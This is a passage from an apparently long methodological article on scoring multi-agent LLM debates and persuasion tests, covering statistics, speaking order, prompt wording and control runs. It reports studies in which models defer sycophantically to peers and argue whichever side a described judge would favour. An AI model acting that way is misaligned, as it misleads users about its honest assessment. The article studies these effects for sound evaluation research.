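Two models that behave identically can also get different consensus rates if their debates have a different mix of starting gaps. Suppose each model reaches consensus in 90% of debates that start one step apart and 50% of those that start three steps apart. If the first model has 80 debates with the small gap and 20 with the large one, its consensus rate is 82%. If the second has 20 with the small gap and 80 with the large one, its rate is 58%.

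Reporting the average gap helps, but reporting results separately for each gap is better. If there are too few debates for that, a researcher can calculate each model's rate for each gap and then average those rates, weighting the gaps the same way for every model.

### How uncertain the scores are

X won four more debates than Y, a difference that chance alone could easily explain. If *n* debates are independent and a share *p* of them end in a certain way, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the overall win rates of X and Y, this is between 4 and 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore about 4 ± 13 points, which includes values where Y wins more often. Y's 28-point lead on wins minus losses has an interval of about ±20 points, so that lead is more likely to be real.

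X and Y debated the same dilemmas, so it would be better to subtract their results dilemma by dilemma and calculate the error of those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this reduces the error when two models tend to find the same questions hard.

X and Y had only one debate per dilemma. Most tests have several, and debates on the same dilemma aren't independent, because they tend to end the same way when one side's case is easy to defend. Treating Liu and colleagues' 1,310 debates, ten per dilemma, as independent would therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

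A standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, multiplies the variance by

1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of debates per dilemma and *ρ* is the correlation between debates on the same dilemma. With ten debates and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,310 debates would carry about as much information as 468 independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but corrections of this size do occur. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

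The formula also shows that adding debates on the same dilemmas soon stops helping. With 20 dilemmas, a consensus rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.2, the interval can't be narrower than about ±9 points, however many debates one runs. Money for more debates is usually better spent on more dilemmas.

The two sides' results in a debate are also linked. Unless the debate ends in a compromise or deadlock, one side's win is the other's loss, so the 2,620 appearances in 1,310 debates are not independent observations. Suppose two persona groups debate only each other and every debate has a winner. Treating their self-alignment rates as independent would make the standard error of the difference too small by a factor of √2, because any chance win for one group also lowers the other's rate.

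Liu and colleagues compared persona groups with a one-way analysis of variance, which assumes independent observations. They don't describe adjusting for shared dilemmas or linked seats, so the evidence for their borderline group differences may be weaker than it looks.

Resampling by dilemma deals with both kinds of dependence:

1. Draw dilemmas at random with replacement, as many as the test contained. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
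2. For each dilemma drawn, include all of its debates, with both seats and every turn.
3. Count *N*, *C*, *a*, *b* and *m* again and recalculate every score from the new counts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval for each score.

The recount in step 3 matters because self-alignment and efficiency both divide by the number of consensus debates, which is uncertain. Shen and colleagues recalculate their denominators in each of 100,000 resamples, and use the same draw of questions for both prompts they compare. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) can draw whole groups of related results, so researchers needn't write the resampling from scratch.

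Resampling by dilemma leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of personas. The 500 personas are also a sample, and each appears in about five debates on average in a full run. A claim about "highly open personas" in general therefore needs an analysis that accounts for the choice of both personas and dilemmas.

The usual error estimates can be unreliable in small tests. *GYROval* says the usual clustered standard errors need at least about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual ± intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and favours a Bayesian model of the groups. Resampling can fail too. If all 30 debates in a small test end in consensus, every resample will also show 100%, and the interval will have zero width.

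### The minimum table

The four counts of endings matter most, because every score except the average number of turns can be calculated from them. A consensus rate and one debater's self-alignment rate don't show how many of the other agreements were losses and how many were compromises. The turn limit and the definition of consensus also belong in the table.

The table below does this for X and Y, with invented values for the gaps. The brackets show approximate 95% intervals. Ordinary formulas are enough to calculate them here because each dilemma has only one debate. With several debates per dilemma, the intervals should be calculated by resampling by dilemma.

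| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas / debates | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Definition of consensus | identical ratings | identical ratings |
| Turn limit (one turn = one message from each side) | 5 | 5 |
| Average starting gap, in scale steps | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wins / losses / compromises / deadlocks | 32 / 40 / 8 / 20 | 28 / 8 / 4 / 60 |
| Consensus rate | 80% (71 to 87) | 40% (31 to 50) |
| Self-alignment rate | 40% (30 to 51) | 70% (55 to 82) |
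| Overall win rate | 32% (24 to 42) | 28% (20 to 37) |
| Wins minus losses, in percentage points | −8 (−25 to +9) | +20 (+9 to +31) |
| Average turns to consensus | 2.5 (2.3 to 2.7) | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Average turns, deadlocks counted at the limit | 3.0 (2.7 to 3.3) | 3.6 (3.3 to 3.9) |
| Consensus by turn 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 16 / 44 / 64 / 76 / 80% | 24 / 36 / 40 / 40 / 40% |
| Average gap left in deadlocks, in scale steps | 1.3 | 1.9 |

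## Setting up debates whose scores can be compared

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both have complete results. One model may have faced more compliant opponents, argued the easier side of most questions or spoken first more often. Experimenters have to address these problems before the first debate, because later calculations can't replace debates that were never run.

### Two debaters, or a persuader and a target

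Letting both sides change their positions, as in the persona debates, is suited to studying how models in a group settle disagreements. Fixed roles make it easier to separate a model's persuasive skill from its opponent's readiness to concede.

In the test by Bozdag and colleagues, the target opened each conversation with a short message about the claim and a rating. The persuader then argued for the claim, regardless of its own opinion, and the target gave a new rating with each reply. If the target reached 5, the highest rating, the persuader stopped early and the conversation went straight to the final decision.

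The experiments used 961 subjective claims, for example that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. They also used 817 false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multi-turn test, each of five models tried to persuade all five, including itself. That makes 25 pairings, or about 24,000 conversations on the subjective claims alone.

For each claim, a target's opening message and rating were the same for every persuader. Otherwise, GPT-4o might have started with a rating of 2 against one persuader and 3 against another.

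The drawback is that the recorded opening rating may be unusual. When Bozdag and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each claim five more times, its most common answer matched the recorded one for only 66% of claims. If a target's opening rating is unusually low, its later ratings will tend to rise whoever argues with it. This rise helps all persuaders, so it shouldn't affect their ranking much, but it can make the target look easier to persuade than it is.

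### Normalized change in agreement

Bozdag and colleagues scored each conversation by its normalized change in agreement. If the target's rating goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the score is

(*s*₁ − *s*₀)/(5 − *s*₀) for a rise, and (*s*₁ − *s*₀)/(*s*₀ − 1) for a fall.

A score of 1 means the target ended in complete support, −1 means it ended in complete opposition, and 0 means it didn't change its position.

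| Target's rating | Steps moved | Steps available | Normalized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 3 | −1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 2 to 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

Moving a target from 4 (support) to 5 (complete support) scores 1.00, which is more than the score for turning a complete opponent into a supporter. This looks odd because the target already supported the claim. The argument for this scoring is that the persuader moved the target as far as it could.

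That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the share of the available movement that a persuader achieved, but misleading if it is read as how much anyone's opinion changed. Bozdag and colleagues also published the absolute changes, and adding the share of targets that moved from opposition to support would help.

A more serious problem is that random variation doesn't average out to zero. Suppose a target at 4 is equally likely to answer 3 or 5 when asked again. Its average normalized change is then (1.00 − 0.33)/2, or about +0.33, even without any argument. For a target at 2 that is equally likely to answer 1 or 3, the average is −0.33. These errors cancel only if the starting ratings are balanced around the middle of the scale. On the subjective claims, average starting ratings ranged from 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 3.41 for Llama-3.3-70B, and most individual ratings were 2 or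 4. Llama may therefore have looked slightly more persuadable than it was.

One remedy is to divide the total movement across all conversations by the total movement available. If one target goes from 4 to 5 and another stays at 1, the average normalized change is 0.50, but this method gives 0.20 because the targets moved one of the five available steps.

The formula also assumes that the persuader is arguing for a 5. In the wedding debate, B argued for a 4, so A's move from 2 to 4 was all that B had asked for, yet it scores only 0.67. When both sides argue for their own ratings, dividing the movement by the gap between their starting positions makes more sense. A's move then scores 1.00 because it closed the whole gap.

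### Telling a strong persuader from a soft target

Bozdag and colleagues average these scores across each model's debates as a persuader to measure its effectiveness, and across its debates as a target to measure its susceptibility. The grid below uses invented scores to show why both averages need a full set of opponents. Each row is a persuader and each column is a target.

| Persuader | Target K | Target L | Target M | Effectiveness |
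|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| M | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Susceptibility | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |

K does better than L against every target. Comparing only K's result against L (0.50) with L's result against M (0.60) would wrongly suggest that L is the better persuader, because M is easy for every model to persuade.

Debates missing from the grid distort the averages. If K had never met M, its effectiveness would be 0.40, the same as L's. Leaving out the debates in which a model meets itself changes the averages for K, L and M to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. This doubles the distance between K and M, because K's average no longer includes the most resistant target, K itself, and M's no longer includes the least resistant, M itself.

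An average can also hide that a persuader works well on one kind of target and badly on others, so researchers should publish the score for every pair of persuader and target.

In the real grid, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about 30% more effective at persuading than Claude 3 Haiku. Llama-3.3-70B was the strongest persuader in the longer conversations, but it was also the easiest to persuade with a single message. Susceptibility differed greatly between subjective and false claims, but effectiveness did not. When Bozdag and colleagues later added four newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade.

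Doing without targets and having a model judge which arguments are more persuasive would take less work. Bozdag and colleagues tried this on pairs of arguments that people had already rated. GPT-4o picked the argument people had found more persuasive 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 51.6% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 49.3%, when guessing would give 50%. These were 2024 models and newer ones may judge better, but anyone using such a judge should first check it against people in the same way.

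### Assigned sides or held views

If the experimenter assigns the sides, any two models can debate any question, and each can argue both sides in turn. An answer that is easy to defend then helps both models equally. Debates in which models defend views they already hold are closer to real disagreements, but a model whose views are easy to defend will score well without arguing well. Each pair of models will also disagree about a different set of questions.

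Assigning sides has a drawback if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started with 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each model each question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and then asked again in different words. They dropped any question on which at least one of the four models changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145.

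In one version of the debates, each side wrote three messages, at the same time as its opponent, and neither side was allowed to concede. Each model argued both sides of every question against every other model. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the transcripts and decided which answer was right.

The strongest debater was o3, which won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. The ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula is

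P(first side wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two sides' ratings. For the gap of 199 points between o3 and Gemini, it predicts that o3 wins 76% of the time.

They then gave each model one rating for debates in which it argued for its belief and another for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their belief. Bozdag and colleagues similarly found that most of their persuaders did better when they agreed with the claim.

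Another explanation for the result of Carro and colleagues is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already agreed with the debaters. It chose the same answer in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, whichever model was arguing for it. Many of the questions were also rather one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater that argued for its belief was therefore probably often arguing for the answer the judge would have given anyway. This undermines the comparison between belief and disbelief, but not the comparison between models, because each model argued both sides.

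A separate check fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, and rated the ones against it higher for clarity, relevance and use of evidence. The arguments for the belief won more debates even though they were worse written, at least in GPT-5-chat's judgement. One could settle the matter by asking the judge for its own answer before each debate and looking at the debates where that answer differed from the debater's belief.

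Assigning sides changes what self-alignment means. Suppose a debater rates a dispute 2 when asked alone, then is assigned to argue for 4 against an opponent arguing for 2. If they agree on 4, the debater has won the argument but abandoned its own view, whereas if they agree on 2, it has lost but kept its view. With assigned sides, the sensible measure is the share of debates that end on the side the debater had to argue, with its own view recorded separately. Self-alignment should be reserved for debates between held views, where it partly reflects how easy those views are to defend. If the rules forbid concessions, as Carro and colleagues' did, the consensus rate is zero by design and self-alignment is undefined.

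Letting a model choose its side doesn't solve this. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, the model often chose to argue the judge's side. Without the description, it rarely argued against its belief. An experimenter who wants the model's own view should therefore ask for it before mentioning any audience.

### Who speaks first

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied speaking order in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and a majority vote in the last round decided the group's answer. The study tested ten such pairings on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each group answered every question twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

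Xu and colleagues also asked each model the questions alone. They then looked at the questions, about 45% of the total, on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group had chosen one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group chose that model's answer, and the weak side's influence is the remainder. In the notation used for the three scores, influence is roughly *a*/(*a* + *b*), or self-alignment with the compromises left out.

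| | Strong model speaks last | Strong model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Group's accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |

When the strong model spoke first, its influence rose by 21 percentage points and the group's accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The advantage of speaking first grew by about 0.4 points for each point by which the gap between the two models' solo accuracy narrowed. Order therefore matters most between models of similar ability, which are also the hardest to rank correctly.

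Liu and colleagues' null result from reversing the order doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they didn't test which side won. If the first speaker won 50 of 100 debates and lost 30, reversing the order could give the other debater those 50 wins without changing the 80% consensus rate.

The designs differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues had both debaters write out a judgement before the debate, so the second speaker had already taken a position. In the groups of three, only the first speaker gave its first answer before reading anyone else's. A weak model that spoke after the strong one might adopt its answer without ever having stated a different one. A strong model that spoke last faced two copies of the same model, which often agreed with each other and could outvote it. Exam questions also have right answers that a strong first speaker can explain, while the moral dilemmas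 were chosen because they have none. A non-significant result also doesn't show that there was no effect.

Speaking first might be a disadvantage in a debate that stops at the first agreement. Suppose two identical debaters each have a 30% chance of adopting the other's rating whenever they write a message, and the debate lasts for at most five messages. The first speaker can write three of the five messages, including the first, so it gives way in 52% of debates and its opponent in 31%. The other 17% end in deadlock. Reversing the speaking order swaps the debaters' win rates but leaves the consensus rate at 83%.

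Carro and colleagues found an advantage for speaking second in another version of their debates, where the two sides took turns. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. With no advantage, the second speaker would win about 145, and chance alone would rarely take it above 162. In five of the six pairings it won far more than 162, probably because it could answer everything its opponent wrote and the judge read its final message last.

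But part of this advantage may come from how the sides were chosen. The first speaker picked its side after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its belief, and it often picked the side that judge would like. The second speaker had to take the other side, so it often defended the answer that its opponent believed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided the debates, had instructions to be objective rather than play the described judge, so it probably preferred that answer too.

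Speaking order can favor either the first or the second speaker, so there is no standard correction for it. The safest approach is to run every debate in both orders, average the results and report how much they differed. Having both sides write at the same time also removes the advantage, but each debater may then adopt the other's answer in the same round. Their ratings would still differ, and the debate would count as a disagreement even though both sides had been persuaded.

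Which messages each model can read is a separate choice from who speaks first. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models forecast the effect of 20 events on inflation, and repeated each debate with five random seeds. The study measured convergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the spread of the forecasts shrank between the first round and the second. Convergence did not differ significantly between debates where the models could read messages from the current round and debates where they could read only those from the previous round. Neither version produced significantly more convergence than a run in which the models saw none of each other's messages.

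A version in which a judge ranked the models and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the next round scored 0.29 higher than the version with messages from the previous round only. The increase may not reflect persuasion, because silencing a model can raise the score even if no model changes its forecast. For example, if the first forecasts are 1, 2 and 6 and the model that forecast 6 is silenced, the spread of the other two gives a score above 0.9. A test should therefore ask every participant for a final answer, including any that have stopped speaking.

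### Stubborn or open-minded

Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. In an early experiment, described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and update their own. They compared a prompt for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that presented those opinions "as additional advice". The second wording made the models more inclined to trust their own answers, so they took longer to agree but reached better final answers. Du and colleagues also noted that the models were rather agreeable in general, perhaps because of their training on human feedback.

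These results are old, but Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. When they told the strong model to be disagreeable and had it speak last, its influence rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When they told it to be agreeable, its influence fell by 11.1 points and accuracy fell by 5.1. The difference between the two instructions was almost as large as the effect of speaking order.

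However, more stubbornness didn't always help. When a disagreeable strong model debated agreeable weak ones, the strong model's influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker models sometimes had useful contributions, which they seem to have given up too easily.

All models in the same role should get the same instructions. To find out how persuasive a model can be, the experimenter should tell the persuader to win and the target to accept or reject the claim on its merits. To study how models settle disagreements, the experimenter should give both sides a neutral instruction. Even identical wording may affect two models differently, because one may follow a request to be open-minded more literally. If a model's rank changes when the same debates are run with a firmer instruction, the rank partly reflects how the model responded to the prompt.

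### When to stop

Studies suggest that a few rounds are usually enough. Du and colleagues saw little improvement after four rounds, and a pilot by Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by then. In Bozdag and colleagues' conversations, most of the change came even earlier. A limit of four or five messages per side is a sensible starting point, although moral disputes may take longer than exam questions. Giving both sides the same number of messages means neither gets an extra chance to persuade or give way.

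Stopping a debate as soon as the two ratings match saves money, but it can count accidental agreement as consensus. Suppose a wavering debater has a 10% chance of landing on its opponent's rating at each of five checks. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The debate would end at the first match, before the debater could change its rating again.

Bozdag and colleagues' final question is a good safeguard. In a debate where both debaters can change their positions, the experimenter can restate the original question after their ratings match and ask each debater separately for a final answer. The experimenter counts a consensus only if those answers also match. Otherwise, the debate can continue until the limit.

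### Choosing the questions

If a question has a right answer, the experimenter can see whether the better-supported side won. But when each model argues for its own answer, a knowledgeable model will often win because it is right. This affects the influence score of Xu and colleagues, whose strong models got 62% of the questions right on their own, compared with 41% for the weak ones. When Bozdag and colleagues had the persuader argue for false answers, knowing the right answer gave it no such advantage. But that test can't show whether a target accepts good corrections. To measure that, the experimenter would also need conversations in which the persuader argues for the true answer and the target starts out wrong.

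When a question has no right answer, a model can't win just by knowing it, but one side may still be easier to argue. Choosing questions that split human judges evenly is a useful first filter, and having each model argue both sides corrects for most of the remaining imbalance.

How easily the models' answers change also matters. Carro and colleagues dropped more than half of their questions because at least one model's answer changed with the wording. This makes the starting positions more reliable, but it probably removes many questions on which argument could have changed a model's answer. Du and colleagues found that when all copies of a model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. It is better to keep the questions with less stable answers and report them separately, with control runs to distinguish persuasion from random variation.

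Some debates will fail because a model refuses or answers in the wrong format. Fewer than 4% of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations on subjective claims failed, but failures were most common when Claude 3 Haiku was the persuader. If a persuader refuses mainly the hardest claims, leaving out its failures will make it look more persuasive than it is.

### A specification

The following plan is practical for a small group of models. With four models and 100 questions, a test with fixed roles takes 3,200 conversations (16 pairings, with the persuader arguing each side of every question). A test with two debaters who can both change position takes 2,400 (six pairings, with each model arguing each side in both speaking orders).

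1. **Roles:** Use a persuader and a target to compare persuasive ability, and two movable debaters to study how models settle disagreements. Don't combine the results.
2. **Opponents:** Have every persuader face every target, including itself, and publish the full grid.
3. **Starting positions:** Ask each model for its view several times, before it knows about any opponent, audience or assigned side. Use its most common answer.
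4. **Sides:** Have each model argue both sides of every question. Run debates between held views separately, and calculate self-alignment only for those.
5. **Order:** Run debates between movable debaters in both orders and report the difference.
6. **Instructions:** Give every model in a role the same prompt and publish it. Repeat a sample of the debates with a firmer prompt and a more open one.
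7. **Length:** Allow each side the same number of messages, and fix that number before seeing any results.
8. **Ending:** When the ratings match, restate the question and ask each debater separately for its final answer.
9. **Questions:** Use the same questions for every pairing. Include some with right answers, and have persuaders argue for the true answer as often as for a false one.
10. **Failures:** Count refusals and unusable answers as a separate outcome for each model and role.

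## Checking whether the argument caused the change

In the wedding debate, A moved from 2 to 4 while B was arguing for 4. To find out whether B's arguments caused the move, an experimenter has to repeat the debate without those arguments and see how often the two sides agree anyway.

Two models may agree after a debate simply because their answers vary between requests. Suppose a model rates a dispute 2 half the time and 4 the other half. Two copies of it will disagree half the time. If the experimenter asks both copies again, half of the pairs that disagreed will now agree, although neither copy has read anything from the other.

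Deference to a known answer can also produce agreement, whether the model treats the other answer as evidence or is merely sycophantic.

Models may also have a general tendency to end discussions in agreement, whoever the other party is and whatever it argues. This tendency does not favor any particular answer, so either side may give way, or both may compromise.

Two control runs help separate the effect of argument from these other causes. In a reconsideration control, the experimenter asks the target again without showing it anything from the other side, which measures variation. In a position-only control, the target sees the other side's answer but not its reasons, so any change can come from deference as well as variation. The pull toward consensus is harder to isolate because it can affect both the position-only run and the full debate.

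### Five copies of GPT-4o

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both controls on a large scale in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o separately answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these lacked later data, which left 1,040 questions with five copies each, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

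Each copy then answered again under three conditions, in separate requests that all started from its first answer. Every request ended with the same instruction to reconsider the question.

| What the copy saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Its own first answer | 37.0% |
| Its own first answer and the other four copies' answers | 46.9% |
| All of these answers and the other copies' reasoning | 50.6% |

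More than a third of the answers changed with no discussion. Seeing the other answers raised that share by about 10 percentage points, and seeing the reasoning raised it by about 4 more, to about half. Someone who ran only the last condition might attribute all of these changes to discussion.

Because each copy went through all three conditions, Hao and colleagues could also follow individual answers. Of the 2,436 that changed when a copy saw its peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in the reconsideration control. The researchers therefore excluded every pair that changed in that control, which left 3,277. In 960 of these (29.3%), the copy adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers alone. In another 487, it did so only after also reading the reasoning.

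The 29.3% may still include random variation, because an answer that stays the same in one repetition isn't necessarily stable. A copy with a 30% chance of changing its answer on any request will pass a single check 70% of the time, and then has the same 30% chance of changing in the position-only run. Its new answer will often match a peer's, since copies of one model tend to switch between the same options. A second reconsideration run would show how many of the answers counted as stable change by chance.

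The 37% is probably higher than GPT-4o's usual rate of change. All five copies had the same prompt and a temperature of 0, which is meant to make a model choose its most likely text every time. They could disagree only on questions where GPT-4o's answer varied anyway, so the sample consists of the questions on which its answers were least stable. Debate tests that pair debaters who disagree also select for unstable answers, though less strongly if the debaters are different models that consistently give different answers.

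The prompts may also have slightly favoured the peers. Each prompt included the copy's own first answer but not the reasoning behind it, so in the full condition it contained four other explanations but not the copy's own.

This study's design can be used for debates like those of Liu and colleagues, but its percentages don't carry over to them. Its questions have right answers, and the exchange lasted only one round. In a debate about a moral dilemma, a model has no calculation to check, and over five turns it has more opportunities to waver or defer.

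### The baseline depends on the wording and the model

Hao and colleagues also showed GPT-4o an earlier answer to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and asked it either to "answer this question again" or to "reconsider this question". It changed 8.8% of its answers with the first wording and 16.7% with the second, perhaps because "reconsider" suggests that something was wrong. These rates cover all 198 questions, including those on which the copies agreed, so they aren't comparable with the 37%.

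The same test showed that a model gives more consistent answers when it can see its earlier answer. When the researchers asked each question three times without showing any earlier answer, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed, compared with 8.8% that changed when GPT-4o could see its previous answer.

A reconsideration control should use the same prompt as the debate, leaving out only the material from the other side. For Liu and colleagues' debates, the control would need to include the same reassurance that either choice is fine and show each debater as much of its own earlier writing as the debate did.

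An experimenter also cannot use one model's baseline for another. In the reconsideration control on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Each model was tested on the questions where its own copies had disagreed. With a model like Qwen3-Plus, a high rate of changed answers in a debate could easily be due to variation alone.

### Is there a general pull toward consensus?

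Some researchers think that language models tend toward agreement even without instructions to agree. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) describes debates between two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One copy played an evidence-driven analyst and the other an ethicist. A neutral moderator supervised them, and their instructions did not call for agreement. The final positions had an average semantic similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

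These similarity scores come from a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. The highest possible score is 1. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the debaters agreed on 88% of their claims. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" will usually get a high score because they share a topic and most of their words. Without the score for the opening positions for comparison, 0.88 is weak evidence of convergence.

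Reza's other experiment is more informative. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, played contrarians and struggled to converge under a neutral moderator. When the moderator's role changed to building consensus, the debaters' final positions became more similar. Any pull toward consensus was weak enough for a contrarian role to counteract, and a moderator could strengthen it.

Shen and colleagues have stronger evidence because they kept the debate procedure fixed and changed only how the prompt described the models' relationship. The description covered how favourably the models regarded each other, how far they trusted each other, or how they responded to each other's proposals. They call the resulting readiness to agree "convergence pressure". Describing the models' responses to proposals as positive rather than negative more than doubled consensus on exam questions.

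Few of the additional agreements on those exam questions came from a minority winning over the majority. When two of the three models started with the same wrong answer, the group reached a correct consensus in 4.4% of cases under the negative description and 4.8% under the positive one. When two started with the right answer, the group reached a wrong consensus in 2.8% and 1.9% of cases, respectively. Most of the increase in agreement must therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the majority, or from groups that started with three different answers.

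On opinion questions, describing the models' relationship as positive produced more consensus than describing it as negative in all six comparisons (two teams of models and three kinds of relationship). But positive descriptions produced more consensus than a prompt that didn't mention relationships in only two of the six cases. Part of the gap between positive and negative descriptions is therefore due to negative descriptions reducing agreement.

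Describing the relationship with the other side as neutral also affects the results. On exam questions, it lowered both consensus and accuracy in all 12 comparisons with a prompt that didn't mention relationships. Controls should therefore use the same description of the other side as the debate, even if it seems harmless.

Agreement is also a poor guide to the quality of a discussion when the question has no right answer. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two transcripts about city planning or politics contained the better deliberation. Consensus predicted their choice only 51–57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Measures of whether debaters responded to each other (67–73%) and whether one debater dominated (65–76%) were better predictors.

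Some of that advantage arises because annotators were instructed to consider responsiveness and fairness of influence. The responsiveness measure also can't replace the controls. A debater earns credit for moving closer to the others' previous average, weighted by an AI judge's score for its reasoning, so a model that merely defers can score well if it writes a good justification afterwards.

Newer models may express agreement more readily than they change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling on 50 opinion questions. Without any instruction about tone, the models labelled 65–92% of their replies as strong agreement with the message they were answering. Yet a model's final answer matched its first in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

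This is some evidence against a strong pull toward consensus, but it is weaker than it seems because the debates didn't have to start in disagreement, and a model whose partner already shares its answer has no reason to change it. The more useful lesson is that debate tests should count consensus from the ratings. If Qian had counted friendly words instead, the consensus rate would have depended heavily on tone, since a hostile instruction cut the share of strong agreement to 10–19%.

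### Adding the controls to a debate test

Both controls fit into a debate test with little extra design work:

1. Save the two starting positions for every debate, and begin all three runs from them.
2. For the reconsideration control, show each debater only its own earlier messages and ratings, and ask for an update in the debate's exact wording.
3. For the position-only control, add the other side's current rating. Each debater still writes out its reasons, so that it does as much reasoning as in the debate, but the other side never sees them.
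4. For the full debate, pass on the reasons too.
5. Use the same speaking order, turn limit, stopping rule and definition of consensus in all three runs.

The last step matters because longer runs produce more matches by chance. Comparing a five-turn debate with asking each debater again only once would make argument look more effective than it is.

Suppose an experimenter does this for 100 pairs of starting positions and gets the following invented results.

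| | Asked again | Saw ratings | Saw ratings and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| on A's starting position | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| on B's starting position | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| on a compromise | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Deadlock | 70 | 45 | 30 |

The ordinary consensus rate is 70%. Only asking both sides again produces 30 percentage points of this, and showing them each other's ratings adds 25. The arguments account for the remaining 15 points, about a fifth of the agreement.

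The rows below the consensus row show that arguments raised A's overall win rate by 14 points, from 24% to 38%, and lowered B's by one point. A therefore seems to have argued better, although the two had almost the same win rate when they saw only ratings. This subtraction works better for win rates than for self-alignment rates or efficiency, which would cover a different set of debates in each run.

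With only 100 debates per run, the 15-point difference in consensus rate is uncertain. Treating the two runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points. Comparing each pair's results across the two runs can narrow it. For example, if 50 pairs agreed in both runs, 20 agreed only with arguments, 5 agreed only without them, and 25 never agreed, the interval would be about ±9 points. In this example, the 15 points are a net difference (20 minus 5), so arguments may have prevented some agreements as well as produced others.

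### What the subtraction assumes

The 15 points measure what arguments add once both sides can see the ratings, not how many debates arguments could have settled alone. Some of the 55 pairs that agreed after seeing ratings might also have agreed if they had seen only the arguments, but the subtraction leaves them out.

Dividing the 70% into parts also assumes that random variation continues at the same rate when the other side's rating is visible. Hao and colleagues found a clear exception in Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74.1% of its answers when merely asked to reconsider but only 47.8% when it also saw its peers' answers. Subtraction would give deference a share of −26 points, but a share can't be negative. The researchers suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied a very unstable model. In such a case, it is better to report the three rates without dividing them into causes. Comparing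 the position-only run with the full debate still shows what the arguments added.

Another assumption is that the content of the arguments persuaded the models, but a model might instead respond to an argument because it makes the message longer and more authoritative. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving each model one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varying the text that accompanied that answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

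| Text from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
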